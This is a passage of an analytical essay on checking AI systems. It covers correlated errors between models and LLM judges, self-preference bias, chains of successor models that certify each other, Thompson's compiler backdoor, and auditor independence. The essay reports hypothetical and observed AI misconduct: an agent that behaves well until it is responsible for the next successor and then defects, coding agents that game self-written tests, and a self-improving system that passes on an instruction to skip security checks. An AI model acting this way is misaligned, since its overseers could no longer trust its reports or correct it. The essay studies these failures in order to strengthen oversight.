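- They compared the number of inputs on which at least two versions failed with the number they would expect from each version's own failure rate.

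The versions failed together too often for their failures to be plausibly independent, at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual programs as "extremely reliable", so the shared failures weren't the result of sloppy work. A few types of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

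People who never spoke to each other made the same mistakes because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem credits this explanation to Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, who published it in 1985. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program fails on a random half of these, and that no program fails on anything else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025%. They actually fail together on 1% × ½ × ½ = 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

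Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed the experiment, and that it had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Voting can still help when failures are correlated, and Les Hatton later argued that it does. But the experiment rules out multiplying the failure rates together and trusting the product.

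Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. The safety committee has a similar problem. It can't wait 30,000 laboratory-years to check its limit by experience. If it combined two weaker checks and multiplied their error rates, it would need evidence that the checks rarely fail together, which is about as hard to get as direct evidence for the limit.

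### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

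Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle can be enormous even though a small one would contain them all. The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs.

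The average overstates the improvement for a typical program, however, because one program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting was very good at overruling this outlier, since no group failed more than 419 times. But when at least two programs in a group made the circle mistake, they outvoted the one that might have been right. A committee of three raters could show a similar pattern, with large gains against errors that only one rater makes and much smaller gains against errors that most of them share.

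*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, than on ordinary ones. This is a problem for safety work because accidents often begin with an unusual case.

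### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Programs are a convenient test because anyone can run them, but the institute's predictor would mostly answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so 42% of the time on one public leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions) and 60% on another (71 models, 14,042 questions). Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given about 13% and 33%.

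Models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

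Part of the trend might come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the right answer, and the study will record a shared error. Excellent models make few real errors, so such cases would make up more of their recorded errors. This probably can't explain all of the agreement, but it is a reason for caution about the trend among the best models.

Newer studies also find a lot of shared error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting didn't reliably select that answer.

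Forecasting is closer to what the Scientist AI is for. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research with different questions, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, with a correlation of 0.77, averaging the three models' forecasts helps little. If their errors are equally large and have no overall bias, it reduces the expected squared error by about 15%, compared with 67% for independent errors.

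Shared errors may not keep increasing as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the opposite of what the two leaderboard studies suggest. The results may differ because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a program can fail in many ways. But several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests, which is more relevant to an institute that wants one model to do everything.

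### Models that rate other models' work, and their own

When one model judges another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

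Goel and colleagues had 9 judge models score 39 other models on 8,707 questions without an answer key. Models whose mistakes were more similar to the judge's got higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was about ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

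The closest match to the institute's plan is a model that judges its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models write programs for 177 problems and then judge whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. They ran the programs to get the true answers. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failed test when it had written the program as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was about 6 for another OpenAI model and between 0.8 and 2.2 for the other ten.

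This is almost the same ratio as Ghanem's, and 20 is even worse than the 10.5 in the waste example. But GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it probably overlooked very few of the other models' failures, and twenty times that rate can still be fairly low. The tests that GPT-5's own programs fail are also likely to be the difficult ones, although Pombal and colleagues report that some self-preference remains when they control for difficulty. On 541 prompts that tested whether models follow instructions, the effect was much weaker and statistically significant for only two judges. A vote among five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

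In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) doubt that most of this apparent self-preference comes from judges favouring their own work. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge favoured its own work, it should have preferred the replacement much less. Across 16 models and 9 data sets, about 90% of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap. The judges were mostly unsure about questions they couldn't answer, whoever had written the answer they were judging. Some real self-preference remained in about half of the experiments.

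This eases the worry that models protect their own work, but it doesn't help much with blind spots. A rater that can't solve a problem is also bad at noticing someone else's failure to solve it. The institute therefore couldn't fix the waste rule by getting the design from another company and keeping the same predictor as the rater. If the other company's agent also combined the containers, the predictor would approve that too.

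### One network as both policy and guardrail

Bengio nevertheless has a serious argument for using one network for both jobs. It starts from the risk that a separately trained agent will learn to exploit its guardrail's mistakes, much as people look for prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules. He told 80,000 Hours that the fully adversarial case is "hopeless", since no guardrail will ever be perfect.

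His solution is to control both the agent and the guardrail. Since one network would both choose actions and estimate their harm, developers could train it not to over-optimise its choices where its harm estimates are uncertain. The agent would then have no chance to learn the guardrail's weaknesses.

This seems like a good answer to the search problem. Whether it also helps with a blind spot depends on whether the guardrail is uncertain in the right places. Suppose the network considers three ways to save storage space and accepts an option only if the top of the guardrail's confidence interval is below 0.01:

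| Option | Containers saved per week | Estimated probability of harm | Top of the interval | Actual probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine half-empty containers | 30 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Stack containers on a higher shelf | 20 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Order smaller containers | 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The network rejects the higher shelf because its estimate of how often containers fall is uncertain. It then chooses to combine the containers, which saves the most space and which it rates as quite safe. Avoiding uncertainty has steered it away from a small risk but not from a large one that its estimates miss. If the interval for combining containers had been wide instead of narrow, the same training would have worked well and the network would have ordered smaller containers.

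Joint training would be safer if the world model were cautious about unfamiliar mixtures in general, even if it had never seen this particular reaction. The engineers could check for this caution with the deliberately flawed predictors described earlier. But the training method can't supply it by itself, because it uses whatever uncertainty the network reports, and a predictor can be confident and wrong.

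Joint training could be better or worse than a separate guardrail, depending on which kind of error is more common. In the earlier example, 10% of designs are flawed and half of these flaws come from a shared gap. If joint training eliminated every other miss, 5% of all designs would still be flawed and pass. A separately trained guardrail that had learned the missing chemistry might reduce that to 0.5%. But if the agent learned to get 60% of its flawed designs past that guardrail, the figure would rise to 6%.

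Bengio seems to accept that independence has some value. He agreed completely when Wiblin said that a monitor built in a very different way would at least be an independent judge, even if it were less intelligent. His short-term plan has this advantage because the Scientist AI checks agents that other companies have trained. The long-term plan gives up much of it in return for protection against an agent that attacks its guardrail. The institute could still add an outside check to a jointly trained system, and by the arithmetic above, even a mediocre one would probably be worth having.

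### Separate prompts, copies and fine-tunes

An institute with only one predictor might try to make the rater more independent by running a second copy, changing its instructions or training it further. These measures can all be useful, but they fix different problems.

| Change to the rater | What it can fix | What the rater and designer still share |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy | Random slips, if the answers vary between runs | Everything the network has learned or missed |
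| A different prompt | Failure to use something the network has learned | Everything the network has learned or missed |
| A fine-tune on accident reports | Gaps that the reports cover | Other gaps in the original training data |
| A model from another company | Gaps in one company's data or methods | Gaps in public text that both companies used |
| Fixed code that checks container labels against a list | Mistakes about any pair on the list | Omissions from the list, if the predictor helped write it |

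Extra copies are the weakest of these measures against a blind spot. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that if training has consistently taught a model an error, every sample will repeat it, and a majority vote among the samples will make the error look well supported.

New prompts may not do much better. Nogueira and colleagues compared a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Voting among five programs achieved 42% of the possible gain when all five came from the same type of prompt and 44% when the types were mixed. A prompt such as "You are a safety inspector" might still be worth trying, since it is meant to elicit different knowledge rather than a different style, but the institute would have to measure the benefit on designs with known flaws.

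Fine-tuning the rater, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, can close a gap in its knowledge. If the accident reports describe a burst container of nitric acid and solvent, the rater may learn about the reaction even though the designer has not. But someone other than the predictor has to choose reports that cover the gap. If the engineers ask the predictor which hazards the rater should study, it has no basis for suggesting this one.

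A rater from another company is often more independent, but not always. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Nobody has publicly stated that the two are related. Ghanem argues that the usual ways of judging independence fail to detect this kind of overlap. Verification standards require checkers to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developers. Two organisations can meet all three requirements and still use the same model, or models trained on much of the same public text.

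In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem hypothesizes that one model will fail in the same places when it builds, defends and tests software. The paper reports no new experiment, but the studies of paired programs and of judges make the hypothesis plausible. Ghanem also recommends measuring the overlap in failures again after every model update and separately for each type of flaw, because a rater could be independent of the designer on electrical faults but share all of its mistakes about chemistry.

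The same caution applies to people. A chemist who reads that the agent has a 1 in 20,000 chance of injuring someone may look less carefully at the waste rule, and she will then start to miss the same problems the predictor misses. Ghanem suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the predictor's. This takes almost no extra effort and helps keep the reviewers' misses independent of the predictor's, which is what makes even a fairly bad inspector worth adding.

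## How trust passes, or fails to pass, along a chain of successors

A blind spot can do more damage when the system that passes the check goes on to check others. Suppose the institute replaces its predictor every month. Each predictor helps the engineers design the next one and then rates it, and they install it if the rating is good. After about four years they will be relying on the fiftieth successor, and perhaps nobody will have tested any of them independently since the first.

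### The inductive argument

An engineer could defend this arrangement with a short argument:

1. The first predictor is trustworthy.
2. Every trustworthy predictor approves only trustworthy successors.
3. Therefore, every predictor in the chain is trustworthy.

This proof by induction is valid, and attractive because people would have to examine only one system thoroughly. But "trustworthy" has to mean the same thing on every line, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both premises believable.

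If "trustworthy" means "estimates laboratory hazards accurately", a chemist can test the first predictor on mixtures she has already tried. But accuracy about hazards gives little reason to believe that the predictor will approve only accurate successors. An excellent chemist can be a poor judge of job applicants, and a predictor that is accurate about chemistry may be inaccurate about how neural networks fail. It also has to rate a successor that should be more capable than it is.

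The engineers could instead require that a trustworthy predictor also approve only trustworthy successors. The premise about approvals is then true by definition, but the whole difficulty moves to the claim that the first predictor is trustworthy. To show that, they would have to show that it approves only trustworthy successors, that those successors do the same, and so on down the chain.

A predictor is level 0 if it does its own job well, level 1 if it also approves only level-0 successors, level 2 if it also approves only level-1 successors, and so on. A chain of 50 replacements needs a first predictor at level 50, and each replacement may lower the level by one, much as Löb's theorem restricts each formal theory to certifying a weaker one. Ordinary tests check only for level 0. To test for level 1, the engineers could give the predictor a mix of good and deliberately flawed successors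 and see which ones it approves. Nobody could test for level 50 this way, so the committee would need some general reason to expect good judgement to carry over.

A system might also behave differently when its task is to create a successor. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, an online discussion of a proposal by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, gives the example of a research AI that plans to do six-month tasks safely and then defect once it is responsible for the next successor. Its record on ordinary tasks would be perfect. The discussion suggests that people might be able to detect such conditional reasoning, which would make detection the main problem. A predictor without goals shouldn't have such a plan, but the agents it helps design might.

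### Small errors over fifty steps

Suppose each replacement has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that the check misses. If the steps are independent, the chance that 50 replacements introduce no such fault is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 39.5%. To keep the total chance below 1% for the whole chain, the engineers would need to reduce the chance at each step to about 1 in 5,000.

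If the steps aren't independent, the chance that a chain contains at least one fault could range from 1%, if all the faults occur together in a few chains, to 50%, if no chain has more than one.

A rate of 1% per step could arise if 2.5% of successors had a new fault and the check missed 40% of those faults. Real checks can miss that many. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for good sets of tests for a coding agent. Its tests rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the project's existing tests.

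A lot depends on whether the checking gets better or worse along the chain. If the chance that a predictor lets a fault through starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each replacement, the chance of a fault anywhere in the chain stays below 10%, however long the chain becomes. If it rises by a tenth each time instead, the chance of a fault somewhere in the chain is about 64% after 25 replacements. Later systems should be more capable, so people who are optimistic about chains of AI systems often expect the checking to improve, but a more capable checker also has a more capable successor to check.

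### When a faulty system becomes the next checker

On any given night, the committee cares most about whether the current predictor is faulty. The chance of that depends on how often a faulty predictor has a faulty successor. A gap in one predictor's knowledge of chemistry may disappear at the next replacement if the engineers train each predictor on fresh data, but it will probably survive if the faulty predictor helps choose the data.

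The table assumes that a sound predictor has a faulty successor 1% of the time.

| Chance that a faulty predictor's successor is also faulty | Chance that the fiftieth successor is faulty |
|---|---|
| 1% (no inheritance) | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 32% |
| 100% (nothing ever removes a fault) | 39.5% |

An outside check at every step can make a big difference even if it misses many faults. Suppose faults never disappear by themselves, but a chemist catches half of the faulty successors each month, and the engineers fix those before installing them. If her misses are independent from month to month, the chance that the fiftieth successor is faulty falls from 39.5% to about 1%, because an inherited fault has to get past her again every time. But if she always catches half the types of fault and never catches the rest, the chance only falls to about 22%.

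Pu and colleagues describe this kind of inheritance in an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a task-solving agent and its own method for making improvements. The experimenters included tasks that encouraged the system to skip a security check on websites' certificates. It added a permanent instruction to skip the check, which its successors inherited. They kept writing insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. So clean data may not be enough to fix a faulty system if it can keep its old instructions.

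### A flaw that appears in no source code

Compilers have formed chains like this for decades. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need the old compiler's executable to translate the new compiler's source code.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives a harmless example of what the new compiler can inherit. Thompson wanted a compiler for the language C to recognise a symbol for the vertical tab, character number 11. The old compiler didn't know the symbol, so he first wrote the number 11 into the source and compiled it. He could then replace the number with the symbol. The source no longer defined the symbol, but every later version got the number from the executable that compiled it.

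A sabotaged compiler can pass on a flaw in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that it inserted a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. It also inserted both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of the compiler. He could then restore the compiler's original source code, and the login program would stay compromised "with no trace in source anywhere". He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who rely on untrusted code.

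Something similar could happen to the institute without sabotage. Suppose an early predictor rates reports of burst waste containers as unreliable, and the engineers leave those reports out of the training archive. Later predictors never learn about the reaction, so they also rate such reports as unreliable. An inspector could read all the current training code and find nothing wrong.

### Diverse double-compiling

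*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a way to detect Thompson's attack. For a compiler that normally compiles itself, Wheeler uses a second, unrelated compiler as follows:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the unrelated compiler. The resulting program will have different bits from the suspect executable, but it should behave as the source specifies.
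2. Use this new program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

If the suspect executable is clean, the two files should be identical, because in both cases a program that follows the source has translated that source. If the suspect contains an inherited flaw, the comparison will show a difference unless the unrelated compiler has put the same flaw in the new file.

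An attacker therefore has to sabotage both compilers in matching ways, and the defender can choose the unrelated compiler after the attack. That compiler can be slow, inconvenient or even malicious, as long as any sabotage in it doesn't affect the test. The defender needs it only for the test, since relying on it for everyday work would just replace one unchecked compiler with another. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that somebody had deliberately corrupted.

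A pass shows that the executable matches its source code. The source code may still contain mistakes, so people have to read it, but this is far easier than reading an executable. The method also requires the compiler that normally builds the suspect to be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Most compilers are, or nearly so.

### Why the method is hard to copy for trained models

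Training a neural network twice often gives two slightly different networks. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips do billions of additions in parallel, and the order may differ between chips.

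According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally not across different types of chip or software versions. The cost of retraining makes large models even harder to reproduce. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents an exception, a language model whose developers made every training operation reproducible to the last bit. They released the data and a copy of the model saved every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result. This reproducibility makes the main calculations several times slower than in standard software.

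Exact reproducibility would let the committee confirm that the stated code and data produced the predictor, but it wouldn't be enough for double-compiling. Two correct compilers can translate the same source into programs that behave identically, because the source specifies what the program should do. But two predictors may label some of the same accident reports differently even if neither is faulty, and networks trained on those labels will then behave differently. A mismatch between the networks' bits therefore wouldn't indicate a hidden flaw.

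The engineers could still borrow the idea of a second line of descent by having people, or an unrelated model, select the reports and then training another predictor on them. They could then compare the two predictors' answers. If one gives a waste mixture a 0.001 chance of producing gas and the other gives it 0.4, a chemist should look at that mixture. Agreement would be weaker evidence than a bit-for-bit match, since both predictors might have missed the same chemistry.

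### The supervisory tower

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that adding another AI system to check the checker can never provide an unconditional guarantee. He imagines a tower of AIs, each supervising the one below it. The AI at the top has no supervisor, and putting another above it only moves the problem up a level.

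His proof applies Rice's theorem, the limit on general inspection tools described earlier, to the property of keeping the same safety status after the next self-modification. He also argues that a supervisor must be as general as the AI it supervises, since a weaker one could inspect only part of its behaviour. The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Every supervisor can rewrite itself, using a rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
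- Safety means correct behaviour on every possible input, and there are infinitely many inputs.
- Certification requires an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program.

The institute doesn't have to accept these conditions, because its engineers can freeze a predictor while they test and use it. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that people can in principle certify a fixed, finite system at one moment, and that the theorem may not apply if the ways a system can change are restricted. He also points out that the theorem doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

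The theorem is about algorithms that must work on every program, and this is the biggest weakness in applying it to a real tower. If the next rewrite only renames a variable, an engineer may be able to prove that it is harmless. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out certifying the particular supervisor at the top of a particular tower. A supervisor also doesn't always need to be as general as the system below it. In the interactive proofs described earlier, a weak verifier can check a much stronger prover, at least on questions that people can state formally.

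Gumbau Mezquita also considers supervisors that run a limited number of tests. For any such scheme that accepts every system with a perfect test record, he constructs a system that behaves correctly on the tested inputs and badly on all the others. His construction uses the list of tests, so it doesn't work against a secret random sample. If a predictor gives dangerous answers to 1% of the questions in a large pool, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those questions. Random sampling is much less useful if only one question in a billion gets a dangerous answer, and one such answer could still cause an accident.

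Probabilistic assurance can even cover a chain with no fixed end. Suppose the committee accepts a total 1% chance of ever approving a faulty successor. It could allow 0.5% for the first approval, 0.25% for the second, and so on, halving the allowance each time. The total never exceeds 1%, whether or not the errors are independent. Pu and colleagues describe methods that divide an allowance among successive updates in this way. Getting enough evidence is difficult, because by the tenth approval the allowance is only about 1 in 100,000. The tests also have to check for the faults that matter.

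Gumbau Mezquita warns that if a new version starts work before its check is finished, people are relying on an unchecked system in the meantime. This warning applies even without his theorem. The institute can avoid the problem by keeping the old predictor in use until the check is finished.

### The regress of evaluators

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) starts instead from what an evaluator can distinguish. In his example, a judge marks worked solutions whose final answer is a digit from 0 to 9 and whose reasoning is either valid or flawed. That makes 20 kinds of solution, but the judge reads only the final answer and so can distinguish only ten. If a student always confuses 3 with 8, the judge can find out by asking about both and getting the same reply, but has no way to learn whether the student notices flawed reasoning.

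Mahran proves a general version of this. With thorough enough testing, an evaluator can establish that a system draws at least the distinctions the evaluator draws, but not that it draws no others, because a sharper system can imitate a duller one. Certifying the evaluator's own limits would take a sharper evaluator, which would have limits too, and Mahran writes that this regress has "no privileged end point".

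This matters most if the committee is worried that a successor is hiding an ability. If the worry is ignorance, a test is enough. To learn whether a new predictor can distinguish nitric acid and acetone from water and acetone, a chemist can ask it about both mixtures. But an old predictor that treats the two mixtures alike would have no reason to test both, and it would accept the same answer for each. It couldn't discover this gap by examining its own representations of the mixtures either.

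The proofs assume that a system either can or can't tell two inputs apart, that its answers aren't random, that the evaluator tests everything relevant, and that a system hiding its abilities can imitate a weaker one exactly. Mahran accepts that real systems don't fit these assumptions so neatly. He also calculates that a system that can't distinguish two inputs and answers at random has at most a one-in-four chance of passing on both, and less than one in 1,000 if the evaluator repeats the pair five times. So his framework leaves room for probabilistic assurance.

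Mahran suggests adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning. This judge would notice what a judge who reads only the final answer misses, and together they could distinguish all 20 kinds of solution. Two judges who both read only the final answer would be no better than one. Mahran also recommends records that the system under test can't influence, such as a log it can't write to. The regress would be a serious problem if the committee needed an evaluator with no blind spots, but it only needs one that can recognise the hazards in the committee's laboratory. It can test for that with samples whose contents a chemist knows.

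### Handing research over to AI

Some safety researchers want to build a chain of AI researchers. Clymer wants to safely replace human safety researchers with AI agents and leave the problems of much more powerful systems to those agents. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that automating alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) is very important and has a real chance of succeeding. Human researchers may be too few and too slow if AI improves quickly. Carlsmith favours starting with experimental work, where people can check more of the results.

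AI systems can already improve their own programs. Pu and colleagues report results for SICA, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and lets the revised versions write later changes. Over 15 rounds, its success rate on 50 programming tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%.

People could hand over research one task at a time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers relying fully on AI systems for some tasks while keeping safeguards on the rest. Developers would specify the abilities and alignment they need and test for both. The institute could let its predictor rank experiments years before letting it approve a successor. If the rankings turned out badly, the engineers could take that task back.

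But success on tasks with clear results may be weak evidence of success on tasks without them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, examines a plan that begins with agents that do experimental safety research and aren't scheming, meaning that they aren't pursuing a hidden goal. Even these agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong, because the research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise. An agent might run 40 experiments on a new predictor and report them all correctly, but reach the wrong conclusion because it never ran the one about acids and solvents.

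A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that developers can measure capabilities by fairly objective results, such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. They can also usually recover from a failed attempt to make a system more capable, but perhaps not from a failure of alignment. If so, AI systems could become good at building successors well before anyone knows whether they are good at judging those successors. SICA's scores measure how well it completes programming tasks, so they are much better evidence that it can build successors than that it can judge them.

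Gradual handover still seems better than a sudden one, because people have a chance to notice mistakes while they can still do the work themselves. Its safety depends on people keeping that ability. If the institute's chemists stop checking waste rules after the tenth good predictor, they may be unable to recognise a bad thirtieth one.

### Testing the evaluator when it changes

Each replacement in the institute's chain also changes the evaluator. If the new predictor approves more designs than the old one, the designs may have improved or the standard may have dropped. Pu and colleagues propose testing both versions on the same set of designs, frozen during the comparison, and checking their decisions against a reference that the system can't alter.

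Suppose the institute keeps 200 old waste rules in a locked file. Its chemists have tested all of them and found 40 dangerous. With made-up results, the comparison might look like this:

| Evaluator | Safe rules approved, out of 160 | Dangerous rules approved, out of 40 | Share of all rules approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old predictor | 150 | 10 | 80% |
| New predictor | 158 | 18 | 88% |

Without the chemists' results, the engineers would see only that the new predictor approves more rules, and they might welcome this as a drop in false alarms. Those results show that it approves 8 more safe rules and 8 more dangerous ones, so the committee might reasonably refuse to install it as an evaluator, even if it ranks experiments better.

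The reference has to stay protected because a system can learn to pass a test without improving in the way people want. Pu and colleagues describe a study in which coding agents wrote their own tests and could keep doing well on them while getting worse on sealed tests. The institute would have a similar problem if its engineers used the locked file both to improve the next predictor and to approve it. They would need new rules for the final check. The file also has to cover the right hazards, since two predictors that both miss the acid reaction will look fine if none of the 200 rules involves it.

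A better evaluator doesn't necessarily produce better successors, so Pu and colleagues recommend a separate comparison for changes to the improvement process. Researchers start two runs from the same system, with the same tasks and budget, but use the old process in one and the revised process in the other. They then test the successors from both runs in the same way. Pu and colleagues cite a review that found 26 studies claiming to improve an AI system's method of improvement, of which only four compared earlier and later versions from identical starting points with matched budgets.

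## What auditing teaches about independence

The locked file of waste rules protects the institute only if the people who keep it aren't also responsible for the predictor. Accountants have long dealt with this kind of problem, because companies usually pay the auditors who check their accounts. Their rules are about people and firms, but some of the reasoning also applies to a predictor that rates its own designs.

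### The self-review threat

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code of ethics lists five threats to an auditor's judgement. Auditors may have money at stake, have argued the client's case to others, be too close to the client's managers, or be afraid of them. The fifth, the self-review threat, arises when auditors have to rely on earlier work by themselves or their own firm, and so may fail to judge that work properly.

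Suppose an accounting firm values a company's warehouses at 40 million euros, and the company puts this figure in its accounts. If the same firm then audits the accounts, its auditors may not want to report that their colleagues were wrong. They may also use the firm's usual method, repeat the mistake and honestly arrive at 40 million again.

The code is strictest about listed companies, banks and other organisations that matter to the wider public. Since December 2022, it has banned an audit firm from doing other work for such a client if the work might create a self-review threat. This threat arises if the results of the work could affect the accounts and the firm's auditors would have to evaluate or rely on those results. For other clients, the firm can sometimes use safeguards instead, such as a review by someone who wasn't involved in the work.

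The institute's predictor would fail this test because its answers went into the agent's design and its safety rating is a judgement of that design. The committee can apply the rule without suspecting that the predictor has goals.

### Interest, method and information

"Independent" can mean at least three things here. A checker has independence of interest if it gains nothing from approving the work. It has independence of method if it reaches its judgement in a different way from the designer, so that one mistake is less likely to mislead both. It has independence of information if it can get the relevant facts without relying on the designer to supply them. A checker can have any of these without the others:

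| Checker of the laboratory agent | Interest | Method | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor that helped design it | Yes, if training worked as planned | No | No |
| A consultant who asks the same predictor | Yes | No | No |
| A chemist who earns a bonus when the agent starts work | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chemist from elsewhere who sees only the engineers' summary | Yes | Yes | No |

A predictor without goals has at most independence of interest, and its users still have interests. Suppose its estimate of the agent's risk ranges from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000 per year, depending on how the question is worded. Engineers behind schedule could try ten wordings and send the committee the lowest estimate. This resembles what accountants call "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor who will accept the accounting treatment it wants. The committee could prevent this by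 choosing the question itself and asking for a record of every query.

### Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also carried out some of Enron's internal audits, so as external auditor it was partly reviewing its own work.

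Some of Enron's worst accounting involved four entities called the Raptors. Enron had already reported gains on various investments and didn't want to report losses if their prices fell, so the Raptors promised to cover the losses. But they would have to pay largely out of Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. When its shares fell along with the investments, the Raptors could no longer pay. According to a February 2002 report by a committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, these arrangements had inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion in just over a year.

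Andersen had charged more than $1 million for helping to structure the Raptors and decide how to account for them. The Powers report concluded that the firm had failed to provide the objective judgement that should have stopped the transactions. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to parts of Enron's accounting, but Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained about him.

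Independence of interest clearly failed, since Andersen risked losing one of its largest clients. Independence of method failed as well, because the auditors would have had to find fault with reasoning that their own firm had helped to develop. Information was less of a problem with the Raptors, which Andersen knew from the inside. (Its chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld important facts about another entity, Chewco.)

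### What the separation of audit and consulting achieved

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002. The act bans auditors from selling eight kinds of service to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. A company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, must hire the auditor and approve any other work it does for the company in advance. The partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years.

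It is harder to tell whether this separation improves audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that most of this result depended on how the researchers measured fees and adjusted for the companies' performance. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) looked at companies in financial trouble and found no sign that auditors with larger consulting fees were less willing to warn that a client might fail.

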